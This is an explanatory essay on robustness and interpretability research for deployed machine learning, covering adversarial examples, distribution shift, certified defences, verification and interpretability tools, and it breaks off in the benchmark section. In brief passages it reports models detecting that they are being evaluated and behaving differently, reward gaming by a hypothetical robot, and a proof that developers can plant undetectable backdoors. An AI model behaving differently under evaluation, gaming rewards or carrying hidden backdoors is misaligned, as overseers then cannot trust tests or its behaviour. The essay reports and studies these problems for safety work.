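# Robustness and Interpretability Research as Safety Work for Deployed Machine Learning Systems

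## What robustness and interpretability mean, and why deployment strains both

Robustness research studies whether a machine learning system keeps working on inputs unlike the ones it learned from, including inputs that an attacker has chosen. Interpretability research studies what a system computes and why. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) describe robustness research as the study of systems that seem to work well in general but fail in certain circumstances, and interpretability research as the search for ways to turn a model's millions or billions of internal numbers into something people can understand. Both matter most once a system is deployed to read X-rays, steer a car or answer strangers' questions, because its designers no longer choose the inputs it receives.

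### What a test score covers

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers collect examples with known answers, such as chest scans that doctors have labelled "pneumonia" or "healthy", and a training program, rather than a person, adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs mostly match the labels. A model could match them by memorising the examples, so developers normally split the examples at random beforehand, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other.

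The random split makes the test fair but limits what it can show, because both parts are samples from the same training distribution, the range of situations from which the examples came. A high score is good evidence of how the model will perform on further inputs from that range, but little evidence of how it will perform on others. The test also cannot distinguish between two rules that differ only outside that range.

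In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three work on similar pictures. The network learned to use position, and when the researchers moved the stars and moons around, its accuracy fell to chance. Position was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Collecting more pictures of the same kind would not have helped, because position would have predicted the answer in those too.

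Moving the shapes created a distribution shift, which is a difference between a model's training inputs and the inputs it receives in use. Shifts are usually unintended, whereas an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. In their 2018 tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter show a photograph that an image classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. They add a faint, non-random pattern of noise, too weak to change what a person sees, and the classifier labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence. They compare the pattern to a needle in a haystack. Ordinary testing misses it because a random sample of photographs will almost never contain it.

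### Average loss and worst-case loss

Two formulas make the difference exact. Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on input $x$, and $y$ for the correct answer. The loss $L(f(x), y)$ is a number that grows as the output departs from the correct answer. Ordinary training tries to make the average loss, or risk, small:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_0}\left[L(f(x), y)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, here over inputs and answers from the training distribution $p_0$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an opponent inside the average:

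$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_0}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

The opponent may add any change $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$. For images, researchers often let each pixel's value change by at most $\varepsilon$. The formula first takes the maximum for each input, which corresponds to the worst permitted change, and then averages over inputs.

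Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 photographs correctly, but for 40 of those 95, some permitted change would make it give a wrong answer. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the ordinary risk is 0.05 and the adversarial risk is 0.45. The adversarial risk can never be lower than the ordinary risk, because the opponent can always leave a photograph unchanged.

In the adversarial formula, the attacker solves the inner maximum, and the defender chooses parameters that keep it small. A model with an adversarial risk near zero would be guaranteed to resist every permitted change on all but a tiny share of inputs. In practice, this risk is hard to measure. Mądry and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the worst case, so the measured risk is only a lower bound, and a failed attack does little to prove that a model is robust.

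The second problem is the limit $\varepsilon$. Most of this research concerned tiny changes, and Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) warned in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* against relying too heavily on this simplification. Malware only has to get past the detector, whether or not it closely resembles a harmless program, and someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the picture.

Distribution shift changes a different part of the formula. The loss stays the same, but the average is taken over some other distribution $p^*$ instead of $p_0$, usually one that nobody has specified. A model can therefore have a low adversarial risk around its training data and still fail at a new hospital, whose scans may differ from the training scans by far more than $\varepsilon$. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) asked that a model often perform well under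 $p^*$, and that there be some signal when it performs badly, so that it can act cautiously or call in a person.

### Tools for looking inside

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) says the common term "black box" is not quite right for neural networks, the kind of model behind most current systems, because anyone who has the model can read every parameter and researchers understand the arithmetic. But researchers don't know how those numbers relate to concepts such as "dog". Several tools are meant to help make that connection.

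Feature attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. For a photograph, the scores form a heat map. One heat map that Rudner and Toner reproduce indicates that a network identified a sailboat partly by the ocean around it.

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property, such as a harmful request. Researchers train it on a model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing an input. In the simplest version, according to a 2026 guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers average the activations that a concept like "cat" produces and check whether new activations point in the same direction.

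A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Nobody picks the items in advance, so a person or another model must work out what each one stands for, usually from the inputs that activate it most strongly.

Tracing a model's internal computation means following how some components influence others between input and output. One method, the attribution graph, breaks activations into intelligible concepts and maps their causal effects on each other, according to *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025* (2025), a review by the US advocacy group ARI.

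The newest of these tools translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained pairs of language models, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

These tools address different questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) separates research on why a model made a particular decision from research on how it solves a whole class of problems. It defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. A test set cannot provide prediction on arbitrary inputs,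 which is the main reason to hope that interpretability could add something to robustness testing. According to the review, however, the field was still a considerable distance from most of its goals.

### One scanner mark, two hospitals

A hypothetical case shows how the two approaches connect. A hospital trains a model on equal numbers of pneumonia scans and healthy scans. Patients too ill to leave their beds are scanned with a portable machine, which prints a small mark in the corner of the image. The mark appears on 90% of the pneumonia scans and 10% of the healthy scans in the training data. The model learns to classify scans by the mark instead of the lungs, labeling every marked scan as pneumonia and every unmarked scan as healthy. A second hospital uses portable scanners for half of its pneumonia patients and half of its healthy ones.

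| | Pneumonia scans with the mark | Healthy scans with the mark | Correct answers out of 200 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training hospital | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 90 + 90 = 180 | 90% |
| Second hospital | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50 + 50 = 100 | 50% |

A random test set from the first hospital reports 90%, and nothing about that figure is mistaken. It describes the first hospital.

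A robustness test would break the link between mark and disease. The tester could assemble scans in which half of each group carries the mark, and would see the 50% error rate before the second hospital did. Or the tester could add or remove the mark in each scan and leave the lungs untouched. An opponent who added the mark to every healthy scan and erased it from every diseased one would make the model wrong every time, so its adversarial risk is 100%, although its ordinary risk is 10%. The adversarial figure depends on allowing those edits. A tester who allowed only faint noise across the image would be testing a different weakness, because a printed mark is a large change to a few pixels.

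Feature attribution would reveal the same problem from a single scan, without data from anywhere else. A working heat map would put all the weight on the corner of the image and none on the lungs, but someone would still have to recognise that the corner should not matter. The map also would not show how accurate the model is at the second hospital.

A probe could establish that the model's activations encode the mark, but not that the mark affects the model's answer. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations, and a network can encode information that it doesn't use. A robustness test that erases the mark would show that the model relies on it if the answer changes.

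Real models tend to mix a shortcut with some genuine evidence, so their accuracy drops by less than this one's and the drop is harder to notice. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar real case, a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise hospitals, for instance from a metal token on the scans.

### What changes after release

The second hospital in the example would have trouble discovering the failure. The mark appears on 100 of 200 scans both in the training data and at the second hospital, so the model flags half of all patients in both places. If its stated confidence reflects its training record, it also reports 90% certainty for every scan in both places. An engineer monitoring the share of marked scans, the share of alarms and the average confidence would see no change while accuracy fell from 90% to 50%. A more sophisticated check might detect marks on healthy-looking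 lungs, but it would have to be able to tell healthy lungs from diseased ones. Amodei and colleagues raised concerns about this kind of silent failure in 2016 with a very similar example, in which a classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that no one sends the case to a human.

One standard statistical repair, reweighting the training examples, fails here for the same reason. Developers weight each example by how common its kind of input is in the new setting compared with the old one. This relies on the assumption that only the mix of inputs has changed, and that the chance of each answer given the input has stayed the same. In the scanner case, the marks are equally common at both hospitals, so for a model that reads only the mark, every weight would be 1 and nothing would change. But the chance of pneumonia given a mark fell from 90% to 50%. Amodei and colleagues point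 out that nobody can test the assumption from the inputs alone, which they consider a serious defect for safety purposes.

Checking whether a model is right requires correct answers, which engineers call ground truth. Developers have plenty of labelled data during training but little or none after release. A hospital learns that a model misread a scan only if a radiologist reads it too or the patient's later illness reveals the error. *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, a legal commentary from Mondaq, cites a US government study to make the same point, that reliable ground truth is often unavailable in live operation at the scale monitoring would need. For that study, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on 87 papers and three workshops that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025. They found broad agreement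 that developers should monitor AI systems after release, but validated methods and a common vocabulary were still at an early stage.

Distribution shift is not the only reason tests before release fall short. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, and a model can produce different outputs from the same input. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use.

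Deployment also brings stranger inputs. Even a simple object like a stop sign can appear on a T-shirt, on the side of a bus, or upside down in a traffic officer's hand, to take examples from Hendrycks and colleagues. Each such case is rare, but a fleet of cars on public roads will encounter many rare cases.

Attackers don't sample inputs from any distribution. They look for whatever fails and use it repeatedly, so a weakness that affects one input in a million can affect every input an attacker sends. Keeping the parameters secret is poor protection. On whether limited access gives security, Mądry and Kolter write "In short: No", since an attacker can build adversarial examples just by sending queries and reading the replies.

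Deployment strains interpretability tools in much the same way. A probe is a trained classifier, so it too can fail on inputs unlike its training data. Astral Codex Ten notes that a probe for cats covers only the contexts its makers thought to include, and could miss cats used as a metaphor. Translations of activations into text can also contain plainly false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the translation for a passage about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions. They read the output for recurring themes and confirm anything important by independent means. This is workable in an investigation that takes days, but much harder for a system that handles live requests.

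### How the two fields came to count as safety work

Neither field began as a branch of AI safety. Toner and Acharya, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found almost no papers from before 2014 in the groups they class as robustness research, and rapid growth from around 2017. The two most cited papers introduced adversarial examples. Interpretability research grew over the same years, with the European Union a close second to the United States. Toner and Acharya suggest that Europe's 2016 privacy law may have helped, since it raised the prospect of a legal right to an explanation.

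The largest group of robustness papers in the search, 4,406 out of 6,154, deals almost entirely with adversarial examples. The search left out "distributional shift" as a keyword because the phrase is common throughout machine learning, so these numbers don't show that researchers neglected ordinary shift.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did much to connect this technical work to the safety debate. Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, because they thought the focus on superintelligent machines in public discussion in 2016 invited needless speculation. They named five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker, game its reward, act badly because people can check its work only occasionally, or learn by dangerous experiment. The fifth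 problem was distribution shift, in which habits the robot learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor. The list did not include deliberate attacks or interpretability.

In September 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, a scheme that had a place for both robustness and interpretability. Robustness covered hostile inputs as well as distribution shift. Rudner and Toner adopted the scheme in a 2021 overview for CSET. They defined specification as whether a system's behaviour matches its designer's intentions, robustness as whether it stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and assurance as whether human operators can analyse and understand it. They contrasted machine learning with aircraft, where engineers can validate a design and show that its chance of failure is extremely low. They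 treated interpretability as a means to assurance, but acknowledged that the tools for it were still limited and advised using simpler models wherever possible.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* reorganized the field the same year under four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment (building models that pursue human values which are hard to specify), and systemic safety, which concerns the setting around a model, such as its exposure to cyberattack. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) identifies monitoring and systemic effects as the 2021 agenda's additions to the 2016 one. Monitoring included detecting unusual inputs, stating confidence honestly, and searching for hidden behaviour inside a model. Hendrycks and colleagues also argued that ordinary software engineering practices would not carry over, because a trained network has no separate modules to inspect and a short patch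 cannot rid it of errors.

They also argued for starting early, citing an estimate from a report for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. They defined safety research as concentrating on cases where greater capability can be expected to make a system less safe, or where the problem is otherwise likely to get harder within the decade. Plenty of work on accuracy under distribution shift would not obviously qualify, since a better model may make fewer mistakes anyway. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) finds that earlier studies mostly treated the connection between shift and safety as an informal analogy between general ideas, without matching particular causes of shift to particular safety problems.

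## What can be proved about a model before release

A failed attack proves little, because a better one may exist. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke most of the defences that researchers had supported only with experiments. A proof could cover every permitted change to an input, including changes nobody has thought of. Several kinds of proof are available, but each relies on an assumption about the inputs that may not hold in deployment.

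### Adding noise to get a guarantee

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a second classifier $g$ that is easier to reason about. To classify an image, $g$ makes many copies of it, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of every copy, runs $f$ on all of them and returns the most common answer. Write $p_A$ for the probability that $f$ gives the top answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ gives the same answer for every altered image closer to the original than

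$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the point on the standard bell curve with that area to its left, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28. Distance means the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, $\sigma$ is 0.5, and $f$ labels 90% of the noisy copies of a chest scan "pneumonia" and 10% "healthy". Then $R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28)$, or about 0.64. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, an attacker who changed one pixel by 163, or a thousand pixels by 5 each, could not alter the answer. If $f$ labeled 99% of the copies "pneumonia", $R$ would rise only to 1.16.

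The proof works because an attacker who shifts the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily when the shift is small compared with $\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues found that the shift does the most damage when $f$ has a flat boundary at right angles to it. With that $f$, a shift of size $d$ lowers the share of "pneumonia" answers to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$. In the example, this share reaches one half at $d = 0.64$, where the majority flips. They also proved that certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about $f$.

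The argument does not depend on how $f$ works inside, so smoothing worked on networks that were too large for every other certified defence in 2019. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best smoothed classifier at radius 0.5 gave a correct and certified answer on 49% of images, and the best at radius 3 did so on 12%. The noise also lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs, which was 67% for the first classifier and 44% for the second.

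The guarantee applies to $g$, not $f$, so a developer who wants it in service has to deploy $g$, which means running $f$ many times for each input. Developers also cannot compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower bound. This leaves a small chance, which they can set in advance, that a certificate is wrong.

### Proving a property over a whole region

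Formal verification takes a trained network as it is and tries to prove that, for every input in a given region, the output meets a given condition. Many networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a toy network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 might compute $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x)$, then output $h_1 + h_2$. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

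Bound propagation pushes the whole range of inputs through the network, layer by layer. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ can't both be large. Carrying linear bounds forward instead of plain ranges gives a tighter result. Between −1 and 1, $h_1$ is never above $(1+x)/2$ and $h_2$ is never above $(1-x)/2$. The $x$ cancels when these are added, so the output can't exceed 1. Splitting the input region also works. When $x$ is positive, $h_2$ is zero and the output is at most 1, and the negative half works the same way. Today's best verifiers start with linear bounds and split wherever the bounds are too loose.

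In constraint solving, the engineer writes the network's arithmetic as a set of constraints, adds the constraint that the output exceeds 1.5, and has a solver look for an input that satisfies them all. Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds throughout the region. Each ReLU can be on or off, so $n$ of them allow up to $2^n$ combinations. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved the problem NP-complete, so no known method avoids enormous running times in the worst case. Their solver lets ReLU constraints fail temporarily and repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into separate on and off cases only if that ReLU keeps needing repair. Often, after the solver had split about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds settled all the others.

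The test case was ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its designers had relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified flight hardware, and were exploring a replacement made of 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and both speeds) and scores five options: carry on, or turn left or right, weakly or strongly. Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out a bad answer between the simulated points.

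Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. They proved, for 42 networks, that when the intruder is directly ahead in the situations they specified, the network never advises carrying on. Another property failed, and the counterexample confirmed a mismatch with the lookup table that simulations had already suggested. A third failed in 35 networks, but their behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the property was wrong. People have to write these properties, and a proof shows only that a network satisfies them as written. Proving all ten, for instance, would not establish that aircraft following the advice will avoid each other. The solver also used rounded arithmetic, so even its proofs were not quite certain.

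### How large a network the verifiers can handle

In 2017, proving the first of those properties on 41 networks took about four and a half days of computing, and four more networks ran out of time. Verifiers have improved much since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The field has also grown busier, with 13 tools in that year's rankings. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 teams took part the year before.

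The table gives results for the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, on networks of different sizes.

| Network's task | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
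| Photograph classification (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small-image classification (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The 138 million figure is less impressive than it looks, because some of the 18 questions allowed changes to only a single pixel. Architecture matters as much as size. Transformers, the design behind language models, contain more kinds of nonlinear step than a plain ReLU network, and the two in the table's last row are deliberately shallow and narrow. Even so, the winner left more than a third of the questions about them unresolved, although each pixel could change by at most one step on the 255-step scale. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions. That result is hard to judge because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every case with a known adversarial example, so a false proof would go unnoticed.

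Verification tools sometimes produce false proofs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one verdict that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, made none. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that others can check.

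Aviation regulators are interested in networks of about the second row's size. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, examined how formal methods could support the approval of machine learning in aircraft. According to a presentation by Cofer (2023), the project's demonstration case was estimating a component's remaining useful life, which is also what the networks that Collins contributed to the competition do. Seven tools settled all 62 questions about those networks. The rules are still being developed. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and EUROCAE's *WG 114*, a European standards group, set a target of the end of 2026 for a standard on aircraft systems that use machine learning.

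### A promised hit rate, on average

Conformal prediction gives up on certainty about individual inputs and can therefore cover a model of any size. The model returns a set of answers, and the guarantee concerns how often the set contains the right one:

$$P\left(Y \in C(X)\right) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

$C(X)$ is the set for input $X$, $Y$ is the correct answer, and the developer chooses $\alpha$, the tolerated rate of misses.

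In the most common version, the developer sets aside labelled examples that the model did not train on. Say there are 99 scans and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Each scan gets a score for how badly its correct diagnosis fits the model's output, such as one minus the probability the model gave that diagnosis. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new scan, the set contains every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold, which may be "pneumonia", "healthy" or both.

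The proof is by counting. If the new scan comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling in the lowest 90. This assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 scans was equally likely. The result holds even for a poor model, though its sets will be large and uninformative. The 90% is an average over patients, and the rate for a rare group can be much lower.

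Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the coverage theorem no longer applies. For example, the developer of the earlier model that relies on a scanner mark instead of the lungs might aim for 80% coverage. The correct diagnosis scores 0.1 when it agrees with the mark and 0.9 when it doesn't. At the training hospital, 90% of correct diagnoses score 0.1, so with enough calibration scans from there, the threshold is almost certain to be 0.1, and every prediction set contains only the diagnosis the mark suggests. These sets contain the correct diagnosis 90% of the time at the training hospital and 50% of the time at the second hospital.

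Statisticians have found partial repairs. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the guarantee by reweighting the calibration examples, provided the developer knows the right weights or can estimate them accurately. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), estimating the weights is feasible mainly when only the mix of inputs or only the mix of answers has changed. This repair therefore fails at the second hospital, where the link between mark and disease changed. For gradual drift, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use weights that can favour recent examples, and lose less coverage than the standard method. Under arbitrary shift, according to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), online methods can still guarantee coverage on average over a stream of data. That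 guarantee is weaker, since extra caution next week can offset a run of failures this week. The methods also need to be given the correct answers as the data arrive.

### Certificates for language models

Formal verification is far from handling a full-sized language model. The vision transformers in the table above have roughly a millionth as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, that works towards verifying large GPT models, but the competition's language benchmark doesn't test verification of the language model itself. The language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifiers check a separate network of about 4,000 parameters that classifies the result, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a human. They check a box that encloses the numbers for several paraphrases of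 a sentence. The two best tools settled all 1,080 questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs don't cover the language model's step, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

Statistical certificates scale better, but they can also become less reliable when the data distribution shifts. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) applied conformal prediction to a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to predict how heavily users forward Telegram posts. Coverage fell from 88.6% to 81.1% as the data drifted over time.

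*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) looked for a level of stated confidence above which a model could answer without a human. The procedure certified only three combinations of model and test at an error limit of 20%, and none at 10%. Thresholds chosen on ARC, a set of school science questions, were then applied without recalibration to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B answered 96% of the questions and got about half of its answers wrong.

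*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (November 2026) proves upper limits on the error rates of guardrail models, which judge whether another model's replies are safe. Each limit depends on the guardrail model's performance on its training examples and on how much information it takes to describe what training changed. A large model that is adjusted only briefly can therefore have a tight limit, and the method gave meaningful limits for five guardrail models without separate validation data. However, the examples must come from one fixed, deployed generator, so the limits don't cover a new version of that generator or an attacker who searches for the guardrail model's mistakes.

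The most dependable approach may be to certify a model's outputs rather than the model itself. In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026), a language model proposes engineering designs, and a separate program calculates the certified quantities from fixed inputs. Neither Gemini nor Llama 3.3 70B obtained any false certificates. Llama, the weaker model, differed only in succeeding less often, on 33 of 50 achievable goals compared with Gemini's 44. This approach requires a program that can calculate the right answer, which engineers have for an electrical circuit but not for whether a reply to a troubled teenager is harmful.

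### The wrong threat, and faults that no test can find

Smoothing and much of formal verification certify models against small changes, but the actual danger may be a large one. If the scanner's mark is a square of 20 by 20 pixels, switching it from black to white is a change of size 20, about 31 times the radius in the earlier example. The mark-reading model could even get excellent certificates for the wrong reason, because faint noise can't hide a bold mark and so wouldn't change the model's answers much.

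Researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) covers versions of smoothing that certify regions of other shapes. In the 2026 competition, one benchmark attached an image generator to a digit classifier so that the region consisted of slanted digits, and six tools settled all 72 questions. Such a proof relies on the generator depicting real slants accurately. Another benchmark covered movements of a robot's camera. The best tools proved 93 of 100 cases, but the movements were on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre.

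An explanation of the model might reveal the shortcut if proofs about inputs miss it, but explanations have mathematical limits too. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) covers attribution methods whose scores add up to the model's output relative to a baseline, and for which the scores of two models added together are the sum of their separate scores. These include the popular methods SHAP and integrated gradients. Suppose one of these methods gives an applicant's income a score of +0.2 in a bank's model. The theorem shows that, if the class of possible models is rich enough, a small pay rise would raise the applicant's rating in one model with that score and lower it in another. Someone who sees only the score can do no better than guess which model the bank has.

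This doesn't show that attribution misleads people about typical trained networks, which would have to be tested by experiment. A simple alternative for this question is to raise the income and run the model again.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related result about feature rankings. Suppose the scanner mark always appears together with a particular posture. One training run might produce a model that uses the mark, and another an equally accurate model that uses the posture. No ranking that places one feature above the other can both describe each model faithfully and stay the same between runs. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two features unranked.

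It is harder to prove a model robust when its developer is dishonest. Goldwasser and colleagues, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), prove that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that only they know how to trigger, and that under standard cryptographic assumptions no feasible test can detect it. This is true of any kind of model if testers can only query it, and of models trained by certain methods even if testers can inspect every parameter and all the training data. No verifier can quickly prove the clean version of such a model robust, because the same check would fail on the backdoored version and expose it. Smoothing still gives some protection, because its theorem assumes nothing about $f$ and so holds even if $f$ has a backdoor, but only against triggers smaller than the certified radius.

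### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

One line of research tries to use interpretability and proof to improve each other. The goal is a guaranteed lower limit on a model's accuracy over a specified set of inputs. Running the model on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this soon becomes impossible. A model that picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 has about 16.8 million possible inputs, and each additional number multiplies the count by 64. Someone who knows how the model finds the largest number could reason about groups of inputs at once.

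In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues tested whether understanding how a model works makes it easier to prove how accurate it is. They studied small one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest number from a list, wrote proofs that used varying amounts of understanding, and found preliminary evidence that more understanding made the proofs shorter. Writing a proof from an explanation is also a stricter check on the explanation than asking whether it sounds plausible. If the explanation misses part of the mechanism, the proof has to rely more on pessimistic assumptions, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee.

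The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. An explanation only approximates a network's calculations, and the remaining errors follow no pattern that could be described briefly. A proof has to assume that every error is as damaging as possible, and the losses compound. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead, which would give up the certainty of a proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) names two successors, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), and treats the method mainly as a way to judge explanations by their accuracy and simplicity.

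## Benchmark experiments on unfamiliar and hostile inputs

Proofs cover only inputs that someone can describe in advance, so most evidence about robustness comes from experiments. Researchers run a model on inputs that differ from its training data and count the errors.

### Holding out a hospital

To build a distribution shift benchmark, researchers sort their examples by origin, such as the hospital, camera, country or year. They train a model on examples from some origins and test it on examples from others. They also test it on a few examples set aside from the training origins, so that they can measure how much accuracy drops on the new ones.

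*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets assembled this way, including wildlife photographs from 323 camera traps and satellite images from several continents. One of them, Camelyon17, has about 456,000 small images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect whether each image contains a tumour. A standard model was right on 93.2% of new images from the hospitals it was trained on, but only 70.3% of images from a hospital it wasn't trained on, where guessing would score 50%. Earlier research suggests that most of the variation between hospitals comes from how they stain their slides.

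A gap like this can exaggerate the effect of a shift if the new hospital's slides are harder to read. When they have enough data, Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the test images fixed and change the training set. On a dataset of wheat photographs, a model trained partly on images from the test countries scored 63.3% on them, while a model trained without any images from those countries scored 49.6%. Difficulty can't explain that gap because both models were tested on the same kind of fields, but the Camelyon17 figures lack this control.

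The benchmark can't show how often shifts cause harm, since its designers left out datasets on which accuracy barely fell. It was more useful for testing remedies. Koh and colleagues tried three training methods meant to make models rely on cues that hold across origins, or to raise accuracy on the worst-served group. On Camelyon17, all three gave lower accuracy than ordinary training, at 59.5% to 68.4%. They helped clearly only on a dataset of online comments, where giving more weight to a minority group raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 56% to as much as 70%. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes a similar result from DomainBed, a benchmark that compared 14 methods on seven image datasets and showed that most of the gains reported in earlier papers came from inconsistent testing.

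### Artificial snow and blur

Damaging existing photographs takes less work than collecting new ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which was built by applying 15 kinds of damage, including snow, fog, blur and digital noise, to ImageNet's test photographs at five levels of severity. The benchmark's rules discourage training on these corruptions, because it is meant to measure how well a model handles kinds of damage it was not trained on.

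Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ as the share of photographs a model gets wrong at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

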